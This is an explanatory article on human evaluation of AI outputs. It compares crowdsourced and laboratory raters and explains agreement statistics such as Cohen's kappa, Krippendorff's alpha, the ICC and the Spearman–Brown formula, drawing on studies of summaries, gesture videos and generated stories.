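# Crowdsourced and laboratory ratings of AI outputs: noise, agreement, diversity and replicability

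## What is the difference between a crowd study and a laboratory study?

In AI research, human evaluation means asking people to judge what an AI system has produced, such as a translation, a spoken sentence, an animated character's gestures or a reply to a customer. In a typical task, a person reads summaries that a computer program wrote and scores each one from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The person is called a rater, and each summary is called an item.

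In a crowd study, researchers post the task on an online platform, where raters complete it for a small fee, unsupervised and on their own devices. In a laboratory study, raters come to a controlled room, all use the same equipment and can ask an experimenter questions.

Much of the older crowd research ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks that opened in 2005 and, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Prolific, the other common platform, has fewer workers, but Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* that it lets researchers select people by language fluency, which Mechanical Turk did not.

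### The same task in both settings

In *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021) had a crowd and laboratory participants rate the same 50 summaries using the same questions. Each item consisted of a customer's question from a telecommunications company's German-language forum, the replies, and a short summary of the replies. Other crowd workers had made the 50 summaries by copying three to five sentences from the posts, which is roughly what a simple summarisation program does. A crowd and two experts also rated summaries from a real program, TextRank, but the laboratory participants did not.

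The two groups were selected differently. Crowd workers on a platform called Crowdee first had to pass a German test. Then they rated four trial summaries, two very good and two very bad, that linguists on the research team had already rated. Workers earned four points for an exact match with the linguists and lost one for each step of disagreement. The pass mark was 10 out of 16, so giving all four summaries the same score would earn 8 points and fail. Of 150 applicants, 98 passed. The laboratory participants came from a local participant pool and only had to be native speakers of German.

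Both groups read the same definitions and examples on screen. The laboratory participants also received written instructions beforehand, and an instructor answered their questions on the spot. Crowd workers had no instructor, so the researchers had to find the confusing parts in advance. They tried each new crowd task on students and made at least ten changes to it before launch.

Equipment matters little for reading a summary, and here the laboratory participants also used Crowdee, so that the interface would be the same. Equipment matters much more for sound and video. Jonell and colleagues asked people which of two videos of a gesturing virtual character looked more human-like, and gave every laboratory participant the same laptop and headphones in the same room. Online, a researcher can ask for headphones but cannot see whether anyone puts them on. Gadiraju, Möller and colleagues (2017),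 in *Crowdsourcing Versus the Laboratory*, recommend the laboratory for items that differ only slightly, because background noise or a poor screen can hide a small difference. They also suggest that an experimenter's presence alone may make ratings more reliable. However, the laboratory is an artificial situation, and people may not behave there as they would at home.

| | Crowd | Laboratory | Experts |
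|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 46 | 71 | 2 |
| Ratings per summary | 24 | 24 | 2 |
| Average age | 42 | 29 | 27 |
| Entry requirement | German test and trial ratings | Native speaker of German | Master's students in linguistics |
| Pay | €1.20 per summary | €15 per hour | €30 per hour |
| Help with the task | On-screen instructions only | Instructor in the room | Meetings to discuss disagreements |

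*Who rated the 50 summaries in the comparison by Iskender and colleagues.*

Crowd workers and laboratory participants earned similar amounts per hour, but only crowd workers could raise their hourly pay by working faster. They received €1.20 per summary and took about 250 seconds on average, which comes to about €17 an hour, slightly more than the laboratory paid. The crowd study was also much quicker to organise. The researchers released its 1,200 rating tasks in batches, each of which was complete within a day, while the laboratory sessions were spread over 51 days.

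The last step is data cleaning. Crowd researchers commonly insert attention checks, which are questions with a known answer, to identify people who are not paying attention. Jonell and colleagues hid six among 21 video comparisons. In four, a written or spoken message instructed the rater to report the video as broken. In the other two, the videos were identical, so an attentive rater should have seen no difference. In three earlier crowd studies of virtual characters that Jonell and colleagues reviewed, 28%, 43% and 79% of participants dropped out or were excluded for failed checks or vague answers. Results from such a study describe the participants who remained, who may differ from those who signed up.

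### How much of the difference is the place?

Besides location, crowd and laboratory studies can differ in supervision, expertise, training, pay, the number of raters and the kind of person who can take part. Any of these could produce a difference in the ratings.

Even the careful comparison by Iskender and colleagues varies several factors at once. The crowd workers were 13 years older on average and had passed a test on the same task they were about to do. Each also rated more summaries, about 26 compared with 17 in the laboratory. If the two groups had given identical scores, the study could not have shown whether working in a laboratory made no difference or strict screening had made up for the crowd's lack of supervision.

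Jonell and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the setting. They recruited 24 people for each of three groups (laboratory, Prolific and Mechanical Turk) and chose the Prolific raters to resemble the laboratory group in age, gender, education and employment. Both groups averaged 28 years, and 96% of each had a degree. Rewards were also about equal. Laboratory raters received a cinema voucher worth about $9.40, while online raters received $3.90 plus a $5.50 bonus if they passed most of the audio and video checks. The Mechanical Turk raters could not be matched to the laboratory group. They averaged 41 years, 58% had a degree, and all had to be in the United States. A gap between the laboratory and Prolific ratings would therefore suggest an effect of the setting, though people who sign up for paid online studies may still be unusual in ways that demographic data don't capture.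 A gap between the laboratory and Mechanical Turk ratings could come from the setting, age, education, location or other differences between the groups.

Some studies fit neither label. *Evaluating Interactive Summarization* (2020) screened its crowd workers more heavily than most laboratory studies screen their participants. Of the 231 Mechanical Turk workers who took a first task, 48 qualified, 25 of those agreed to continue, 10 passed the training, and the researchers hired eight. The procedure cost $370, compared with $240 for an unscreened crowd and an estimated $480 for an ordinary user study of the same size. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) used the crowd platform Appen, but its raters were master's students in computing and engineering, the kind of people who usually take part in university laboratory studies. The students rated summaries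 of legal texts from 1 to 5, with test questions included to weed out careless answers.

The same confusion affects comparisons between older and newer studies. The Document Understanding Conferences, which set the standard procedure for judging summaries in the 2000s, relied on a small set of expert judges. Later evaluations often used untrained crowd workers, as *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) recounts. Anyone who compares an old result with a new one is also comparing raters with different expertise, and often different numbers of raters.

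Papers often omit details that a careful reader would need. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the reported details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers often gave the recruitment method and the volume of work, but they often left out the annotators' training, language proficiency and pay, particularly when the task was to evaluate a model.

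### Experts and laboratory participants

An expert rater is someone researchers choose for training or professional knowledge, regardless of where the rating takes place. The laboratory participants in the summary study were ordinary German speakers. The two experts were master's students in linguistics, who first rated separately on Crowdee, the same platform as the crowd, and then met to discuss their disagreements. The meetings raised the share of summaries to which both gave the same overall score from 54% to 82%. Because agreement after such meetings reflects discussion as well as expertise, it is poor evidence about laboratory ratings by members of the public.

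Crowd and laboratory studies usually also differ in how many raters they use. van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, surveyed conference papers from 2018 and found two styles of evaluation, one with one to four experts and the other with 10 to 60 readers. Experts can spot problems that ordinary readers miss, but they also bring their own opinions, and van der Lee and colleagues cite evidence that expert judgements predict readers' reactions only to a limited extent. The suitable group depends on the system. Iskender and colleagues recommend that ordinary users rate systems meant for ordinary users, but even a large crowd of laypeople cannot replace a doctor in judging the accuracy of medical advice.

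### Why people still rate AI outputs

Human raters cost money and take time, so researchers have long tried to do without them. The older automatic metrics, such as ROUGE, count how many words and phrases a machine's text shares with a human-written reference text, so a good summary worded differently from the reference gets a low score. In 2019, van der Lee and colleagues cited repeated findings that such metrics match human judgement poorly.

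The newer substitute is the LLM judge, a large language model that scores another model's output. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tests 37 models as judges, with five different sets of instructions, and concludes that they are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. Practice has shifted in the same direction. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, screened 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences. Their counts imply that, among papers on generating longer texts, 61% included a human evaluation in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. Because the field grew quickly, the number of such evaluations still almost doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025.

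Human ratings are also used to check automated judges. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a judge's scores with human ones across five models and found that they followed the same broad direction but differed in size. With so few models, even fairly high correlations were not statistically significant. For judgements that involve values, such as safety assessment or the evaluation of mental health support, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard that machine ratings have to meet. If the human ratings are poor, a researcher can approve a bad judge or reject a good one.

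Ratings are also used in benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing systems built by different groups at different times. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric summarises performance as a single number. Software usually does the scoring, but Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, also describe "qualitative" benchmarks in which people act as judges. Chatbot Arena compares language models using large numbers of human choices between two answers, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites it as a reference for checking automated judges.

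Human ratings are harder to compare from year to year than multiple-choice scores, because the raters may change while a multiple-choice answer key stays the same. If this year's raters are stricter than last year's, this year's system will look worse than it is.

### Four terms and four claims

If one rater gives a summary a 4 and another gives it a 2, the gap may be noise, which is variation that reflects neither the summary's quality nor anyone's stable opinion. A misclick, a misread question or a lapse in attention can cause it. People's ratings are noisier than one might expect. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommender systems in which 65% of users changed their ratings of the same items within a short time.

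The gap may instead reflect rater heterogeneity, meaning stable differences in taste, standards, language or culture. The second rater may hate repetition and would give the summary a 2 again tomorrow. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which raters' demographic backgrounds influenced what they found offensive, and their social and political attitudes influenced what they labelled as sexist. Better headphones will not remove such differences, and a researcher may not want to remove them.

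Inter-annotator agreement is how closely different raters' judgements of the same items match, usually corrected for matches expected by chance. If one rater gives an item a 4 and another gives it a 2, agreement falls whatever the reason for the difference. Replicability, which some papers call reproducibility, is whether the same method leads to the same conclusion with new raters. The individual scores may change. If everyone in the second group scores half a point lower but system A still beats system B, the comparison has replicated.

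With these terms, the usual case for each setting comes apart into four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A crowd is more diverse than a laboratory group. Gadiraju and colleagues describe the typical laboratory pool as small and easy to reach, for instance students on a single degree course, while platforms offer people of many ages, backgrounds and locations.
2. A crowd's ratings are less culturally biased. This does not follow from diversity alone. A pool can contain people from dozens of countries and still consist mostly of Americans, whose tastes would then dominate the average.
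3. Laboratory ratings are less noisy and agree more. Supervision could plausibly reduce slips, but agreement also rises when raters resemble one another. Twenty students from one department might agree because they were careful or because they share the same tastes.
4. A crowd study is easier to replicate. Another team can post the same task on the same platform, for as long as the platform exists, whereas few teams can rebuild someone else's laboratory and recruit from the same town. That makes the study easier to run again, which is no guarantee that the second run will reach the same conclusion.

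## What do agreement scores measure, and what does a low score mean?

Researchers need a measure of agreement to test whether laboratory raters agree with each other more than crowd raters do. Different measures can give very different results for the same ratings. Some also give different results when the items change, even if the raters behave the same way.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

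Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge whether 100 summaries are acceptable.

| | Ben: acceptable | Ben: not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: acceptable | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Anna: not acceptable | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Anna and Ben both accept 40 of the 100 summaries and both reject 30, so their raw agreement is 0.70. Some of those matches would occur even if neither had read the summaries. Anna accepts 60% of the summaries and Ben accepts 50%. If each answered at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the summaries and both reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree on 50% by chance.

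Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. For Anna and Ben, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. In each row below, two raters agree on 90 of 100 summaries, and their ten disagreements split evenly.

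| Both accept | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the last row, each rater rejected five summaries, but they never rejected the same one. Two people who each accepted 95% of summaries without reading them would agree about 90% of the time by chance, so by kappa these raters' agreement is no better than chance. The low score is fair in that nothing in these ratings suggests that either rater can recognise a bad summary, but it doesn't mean that they often disagree. A yes-or-no question about quality can easily produce high agreement and a low kappa when the AI system rarely makes an obvious mistake.

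Gwet's AC1, in the last column, estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate shrinks as one answer becomes dominant. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes AC1 as more stable when the answers are unbalanced. But a high AC1 may show only that both raters rarely found a particular fault.

Kappa can also rise when one rater is more lenient than the other. If Anna accepted and Ben rejected all 30 summaries they disagreed on, kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.44, although they would still agree on only 70 summaries. The medical study *Inter-rater reliability of a national acute stroke register* also notes that a systematic difference between raters can inflate kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies. A kappa of 0.6 from one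 laboratory and 0.4 from another team's crowd is therefore weak evidence about how the two settings differ, unless both groups rated the same items.

### Ratings on a scale

The basic form of Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories. On a scale from 1 to 5, it counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 as heavily as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses but still handles only two raters. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters, but it ignores the order of the scores and needs the same number of ratings for every item.

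Crowd data rarely fit those conditions, since dozens of people may each rate a different part of the material. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and works for categories as well as scales:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item. D_e is the average disagreement expected if the ratings were assigned to items at random. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With unordered categories, every mismatch counts as 1. With a numerical scale, the usual measure is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. If the average squared difference is 1.2 between ratings of the same story and 2.0 between ratings matched at random, alpha is 1 − 1.2/2.0 = 0.40.

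When two raters use unordered categories and no ratings are missing, alpha is close but not identical to Cohen's kappa, though James calls them mathematically equivalent. Alpha pools all the raters' answers before estimating chance agreement, so a difference in leniency between raters does not raise it. For Anna and Ben, alpha is 0.40 no matter who gives the more lenient rating in each disagreement.

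### The intraclass correlation depends on the items

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the usual choice for numerical ratings in psychology and medicine. It divides the variation in ratings into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from everything else:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from raters and error)

Suppose the quality of a set of stories has a variance of 1.0, and ratings of the same story also have a variance of 1.0. The ICC is 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.50. If the researcher removes the weakest systems and the variance in quality falls to 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1.0) = 0.20, even though the raters are the same people and just as careful. Alpha also falls, because randomly paired ratings become more alike.

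A fall in the ICC from one year to the next may therefore mean that the systems have become more similar. Likewise, a laboratory study of very different items may have a higher ICC than a crowd study of similar ones, even if the raters are equally consistent.

Other indices avoid this, but they measure something different. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an overall agreement of 0.84 for ratings of several kinds of multilingual text. The index it uses, r*wg, measures whether raters give similar numbers by comparing the spread of their ratings with the largest spread the scale allows. On a five-point scale, the spread is largest when half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, which gives a variance of 4. In its simplest form, the index would therefore be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for both sets of stories in the example above. If everyone gave every story a 4, the index would be perfect, even though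 the ratings would not distinguish good stories from bad ones.

The ICC has several versions, which James sets out, so two papers that both report "the ICC" can be measuring different things. If different people rate each item, as in most crowd studies, a rater's strictness is mixed up with random error and lowers the ICC. If the same people rate every item, the researcher can separate the two. A constant gap between a strict and a lenient rater then still lowers an ICC that measures absolute agreement, but not one that measures consistency.

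| Measure | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | A first look at categories | Ignores agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered categories | Falls when one answer dominates |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, incomplete data, categories or scales | Depends on how the researcher counts disagreement |
| ICC | Numerical scales with two or more raters | Falls when the items are similar |

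### The reliability of one rater and of an average

Most evaluations use the average of several ratings, and averages are more reliable than individual ratings. If k people rate each item, the differences between items stay the same, but independent errors partly cancel out and their variance shrinks to 1/k of its former size. This leads to the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists derived separately in 1910:

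r_k = k·r_1 / (1 + (k − 1)·r_1)

Here r_1 is the reliability of one rater, measured by the ICC, and r_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. Turned around, the formula gives the number of raters needed for any target. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a study needs:

- 16 raters per item if r_1 is 0.2
- 6 raters per item if r_1 is 0.4
- 4 raters per item if r_1 is 0.5

Collecting more ratings can therefore make up for noisier raters, and a researcher can calculate the cost. Suppose crowd raters have a reliability of 0.2 and laboratory raters 0.4. It then takes 16 crowd ratings to match the reliability of 6 laboratory ratings, so the crowd is cheaper only if each of its ratings costs less than 6/16, or about 38%, of a laboratory rating. Iskender and colleagues paid crowd and laboratory raters about the same per hour when they compared the two groups' ratings of German summaries. At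 such rates, a crowd this much noisier would be cheaper only if it saved enough on rooms, equipment and staff.

*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) tested the Spearman–Brown formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers use to check whether a program can judge word similarity. In the original study, 13 people scored every pair from 1 to 10, and later users relied only on the averages. Wong and Paritosh twice collected 13 new ratings per pair on Mechanical Turk. When they took one rating per pair from each round, the alpha between the two rounds was 0.574. When they compared the averages of 13 ratings, it was 0.940, close to the 0.946 predicted by the formula. Predictions from only two ratings per pair were also close to the measured values.

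They complain that researchers who publish averages usually report only the reliability of individual ratings, which makes their data look worse than they are. They recommend reporting both the reliability of individual ratings, which describes how well the rating procedure works, and the reliability of the average, which describes the data that people will use.

Individual ratings can be much less reliable than their average. In *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026), AI models turned a given shape into an original drawing, and online raters scored the results for creativity. Alpha was only 0.25 among individual raters, but each drawing had 12 raters, and the ICC of their average was 0.80, which is what the formula gives for 12 raters with a reliability of 0.25. Readers need both figures, because they might dismiss the ratings if they saw only the alpha, or not realise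 how little two people agreed about a drawing if they saw only the ICC.

### Poor agreement about stories, better agreement about systems

Even an average can be unreliable if it is based on few ratings. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduced HANNA, a collection of 1,056 short stories. For each of 96 writing prompts, it contains one story by a person and one by each of ten AI systems, including GPT-2. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

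The averages were unreliable even though the researchers took several precautions. They admitted only workers who had the platform's Masters qualification and were located in one of five English-speaking countries. Each worker saw the human story next to the one to be rated, for comparison, and had to write down the name of the first character mentioned. The researchers rejected any ratings made in under 30 seconds.

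| Criterion | ICC of the average of three ratings | 95% confidence interval | Implied reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.18–0.65 | 0.24 | 13 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10–0.48 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25–0.41 | 0.15 | 24 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16–0.37 | 0.11 | 31 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34–0.55 | 0.22 | 15 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.30 | 10 |

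*Agreement in HANNA. The last two columns apply the Spearman–Brown formula to the figures of Chhun and colleagues.*

The workers earned $0.28 per story, so three ratings of every story cost about $890 in pay. Thirty-one ratings of every story, enough to bring all six criteria to 0.8, would have cost about $9,200. These estimates are rough because the intervals are wide, especially for coherence and relevance.

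Although the ratings had low reliability for single stories, they were much better at ranking the systems. A follow-up paper, *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024), ranked the systems using one person's rating of each story and compared the result with the ranking from all three ratings. The average Kendall correlation was 0.73, which means that roughly six out of seven pairs of systems came out in the same order. A ranking can be this stable because each system's score averages the ratings of 96 stories, which removes much of the error in the individual ratings.

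The figure of 0.73 is an upper bound, as the follow-up acknowledges, because each individual rating also makes up a third of the pooled score. Even three columns of random numbers would each have a Kendall correlation of about 0.39 with their average. Under the same simple statistical model, a correlation of 0.73 with the pool corresponds to a little over 0.5 between two people's separate rankings. That is well above chance, but the two people would still order nearly a quarter of the pairs differently. The HANNA results therefore suggest that three crowd ratings are a poor guide to the quality of a single story and a considerably better guide to which systems are better.

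Such a ranking is also easier when the systems differ a lot, and HANNA's systems date from 2022 or earlier. The follow-up added stories from five newer models and used language models as judges. One judge gave the newer models averages between 3.84 and 4.08, compared with 2.63 for GPT-2 and 1.49 for an older system called HINT. If the same crowd rated only the five newer models, the ICCs would probably be lower and the ranking less stable.

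### Why agreement is not accuracy

If all raters make the same mistake, they agree perfectly. Elangovan and colleagues describe a likely case, in which people take fluent text to be true. A language model that writes smoothly about a medicine can mislead every layperson in the same direction. Agreement would then be high, and adding raters would make the wrong answer look more certain, since the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Even so, nine of the 19 papers that Elangovan and colleagues sampled from leading medical journals used impression-based rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

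The HANNA follow-up had a language model, Beluga-13B, rate each story three times and treated the three runs as three raters. For coherence, the ICC was 0.93, compared with 0.29 for people. Yet across all six criteria, the model's ratings of individual stories had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the human averages. Unreliable human ratings explain part of the low correlation, but three runs of one model will also share its biases, and the ICC cannot detect a bias that every rater has.

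Researchers can also raise agreement directly, by having raters confer. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) describes a study whose raters met after a first round to agree on the criteria, and the linguistics students who rated the German summaries did much the same. Discussion can correct a misreading or lead one rater to give way to a more confident colleague, and the final score looks the same in both cases.

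Raters who fill in a form together can get a perfect agreement score. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review of research on AI systems that look up documents before answering, 32 people classified the papers under many headings. Kappa was a perfect 1.00 for 15 free-text fields, but the paper explains that this text was entered by consensus, so the scores provide no independent evidence of reliability. The kappa of 0.87 for the main classification is much better evidence because it was calculated before a third person settled any disagreement.

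Selection has a similar effect. A test that admits only people who match the researchers' own ratings will exclude some careless applicants and some careful ones with different standards. Those who remain will agree more, and their agreement shows that people can apply the researchers' standard, which may differ from that of the system's users. James adds that tight deadlines can also raise agreement by pushing people towards superficial judgements.

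### Is agreement overrated?

Some researchers think the field should stop treating high agreement as the goal. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) studied ratings of computer-generated questions and concluded that some differences between raters cannot be removed, because people differ in background knowledge, education and ideas about good language. If researchers keep tightening their instructions until everyone agrees, they may reward a narrow kind of text that is less like natural human language.

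*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) examined 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used people to evaluate generated text. Only 24 papers, or 18%, reported agreement, and nine of those used a measure that did not suit their data. The reported values were mostly low, averaging 0.40 for Cohen's kappa and 0.62 for Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff recommends discarding data below 0.67 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, a rule that would exclude most of the field's human evaluations.

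Amidei and colleagues reject that conclusion. One judge may be stricter than another and still prefer the same texts, so they propose reporting a correlation alongside agreement. Their most striking example is Flickr-8k, in which three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which fails Krippendorff's test. But when two experts disagreed, the same one nearly always gave the higher score, and Gamma, a correlation measure, was 0.98.

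The example supports their point less strongly than the two numbers suggest. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores, so it counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement. An agreement measure designed for ordered scales would already have narrowed the gap. Gamma, on the other hand, overstates agreement. It checks whether two judges put each pair of items in the same order, but leaves out every pair that either judge scored equally, which on a four-point scale is a large share of the pairs. Amidei and colleagues note that Gamma tends to be higher than other correlations.

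Differences in strictness also matter more in a crowd study. If every judge rates every item, a strict judge lowers all systems' scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. In a crowd, different people usually rate different items, so one system may happen to get more of the strict raters. Constant differences in strictness then cause errors in the comparison, even if the raters have identical tastes.

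The opposing view is that low agreement often points to a fault the researcher could fix. Elangovan and colleagues list vague instructions, overly complex tasks and unsuitable raters among the causes. They borrow an example from earlier research, the apparently simple question "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters may reasonably ask whether a toy dog, a wolf or a partly visible dog counts. If each rater decides alone, their disagreement reflects the ambiguity of the question more than their tastes. Elangovan and colleagues suggest having experts rate a few items independently and rewriting the instructions if their agreement is low.

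Better rating design can make ratings more consistent. *RankME* (2018) found that ratings were significantly more reliable than with traditional methods when raters scored texts on a continuous scale and relative to other texts. The paper challenged the habit of blaming inconsistent ratings on personal preference.

Comparing criteria within one study can also help explain a low score. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three people marked errors in texts that AI systems had written from data. Their agreement about whole systems was high for incorrect facts (alpha 0.81), but agreement was close to zero or negative for the category "misleading". The same three people marked both categories, so general carelessness is a poor explanation. The "misleading" label was probably too vague, or the judgement too personal, to support a comparison.

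Rewriting the criterion and testing it again helps to show whether low agreement comes from an unclear question or from differences in taste. Amidei and colleagues tried this with seven judges over several rounds of discussion and revision, and some disagreement remained. Their final test had only ten items, so it cannot show how much disagreement is unavoidable in general. But it does suggest that researchers have little basis for attributing low agreement to differences in taste until they have tried to clarify the question.

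As a further check, Amidei and colleagues recommend asking the same people to rate some items again. If raters often contradict their own earlier scores, much of the disagreement may be noise, which more ratings will average out. If they repeat their scores and still differ from one another, adding raters will only give a more precise average of the group's opinions, and that average will depend on who is in the group.

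## What happens when a crowd and a laboratory group rate the same outputs?

Crowds and laboratory groups usually rank the same outputs in much the same order, but their scores match less well. In several speech tests, the two groups' average scores typically differed by a third to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Fewer studies compared how well raters agreed within each group, and their results range from no detectable difference to clearly better agreement in the laboratory.

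### Fifty German summaries

Iskender and colleagues asked both groups to score the 50 German summaries on nine criteria. Six were about the text: overall quality, grammar, repetition, focus, structure, and whether a reader could tell what words like "it" referred to. The other three were about content: how useful the summary was, how informative it was, and how useful the original forum posts were.

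The crowd and laboratory scores differed significantly on only one criterion, informativeness. Even that difference could be due to chance, since nine independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. The two groups also ranked the summaries similarly, with "very strong" correlations on eight criteria. The researchers seem to use that label for values of about 0.8 or more.

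The exception was the usefulness of the forum posts, and the setting probably wasn't the cause. The 50 summaries came from only 27 sets of posts, so raters had less to tell apart on this question. The crowd's ratings were also less consistent for this criterion, which limits how closely they could match the laboratory's. When the researchers split the crowd's 24 ratings per summary into two random halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.87 for overall quality.

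The choice of summaries made a high correlation easier to reach. The researchers used scores from an earlier crowd to pick five summaries from each of ten quality bands, from very bad to very good. Almost any two groups of attentive readers would rank such a collection similarly. Agreement would be harder to reach on summaries from today's language models, because most of them are decent.

These summaries were also made by people. The crowd and the two experts differed significantly on only one criterion when they rated the crowd-made summaries. When they rated machine-made summaries from TextRank, the crowd gave significantly lower scores than the experts on five of the nine criteria, and some workers complained that the text was "robotic". Laboratory participants never rated the TextRank summaries, but they might have disliked them just as much.

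Both groups of laypeople matched each other better than they matched the experts. Iskender and colleagues conclude that the setting had no significant effect on the ratings, but that expertise may have affected them. That is plausible, but there were only two experts, and they hardly agreed at first. Their kappa for overall quality was 0.23 before they discussed their ratings and 0.64 afterwards. For informativeness, it rose from just below zero to 0.57.

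An average of two ratings contains far more random error than an average of 24, and random error lowers correlations. If one expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the average of two experts' ratings would have a reliability of 0.67 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Even if experts and laypeople had exactly the same standards, the expected correlation between that average and a perfectly reliable crowd average would be at most √0.67, or 0.82. Discussion brought the two experts' ratings closer, but another pair might have settled on different scores.

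Crowdsourcing saved very little on pay. Laboratory participants rated about 12 summaries an hour, so each rating cost €1.25, compared with €1.20 in the crowd. All 1,200 ratings cost about €1,500 in the laboratory and €1,440 online, excluding platform fees, rooms and the instructor's time. Crowdsourcing mainly saved time, since the laboratory sessions had taken 51 days.

### Two sets of gestures

Before collecting data, Jonell and colleagues registered predictions that laboratory raters would have different preferences from online raters, pass more attention checks and agree more with one another. The results supported none of these predictions.

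Two neural networks generated the gestures, one from the words and sound of the virtual character's speech and the other from the sound alone. Each participant judged 15 pairs of videos, not counting attention checks, and could call the two videos in a pair equally human-like.

Preferences did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.77). If the groups had the same underlying preferences, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 77% of the time. Raters also took similar amounts of time per comparison, although times varied more on Mechanical Turk. The only significant difference was that laboratory participants wrote longer optional comments at the end. Jonell and colleagues suggest that they may have been more committed to the task.

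Of the 72 participants, 69 passed every attention check, a written or spoken message telling them to report a video as broken. The three who missed one were all in the laboratory. Many more participants, 32, failed at least once to rate two identical videos as equal. Again, there was no significant difference between the groups, even though the laboratory participants worked in a quiet room with a researcher present.

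The online raters were unusually well paid, at about $28 an hour. The earlier gesture study that lost 79% of its participants had paid about $9 an hour. The higher pay may not explain the improvement, because the checks had changed too. The earlier study made the sound or picture unusable and relied on raters to report the problem, while the later one explicitly told them what to do. The Mechanical Turk workers in the later study also needed at least 10,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. The result therefore applies to experienced, well-paid workers, and a lower-paid crowd with no entry requirements could easily do worse.

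### "No significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

A non-significant result means the data could not rule out chance. The two groups may be alike, or the study may have been too small or too insensitive to detect a difference.

In the gesture study, each group made about 360 usable comparisons. If half the answers in one group favoured a particular network, and all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would be about 7 percentage points either side of the observed value. The true interval is probably wider, because each person gave 15 answers. The study could therefore have missed a difference of several points, which would matter if the two networks were close.

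Jonell and colleagues report a statistical power of 0.95 but do not state the size of the difference it refers to. Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size, so a study can have high power to detect a very large difference but very little to detect a modest one.

In the German summary study, experts gave significantly higher scores than laboratory participants on overall quality and five other criteria, but the crowd's scores did not differ significantly from either group's. If the experts and laboratory participants really differed, the crowd's average cannot have matched both, so at least one of the non-significant comparisons must have missed a real difference.

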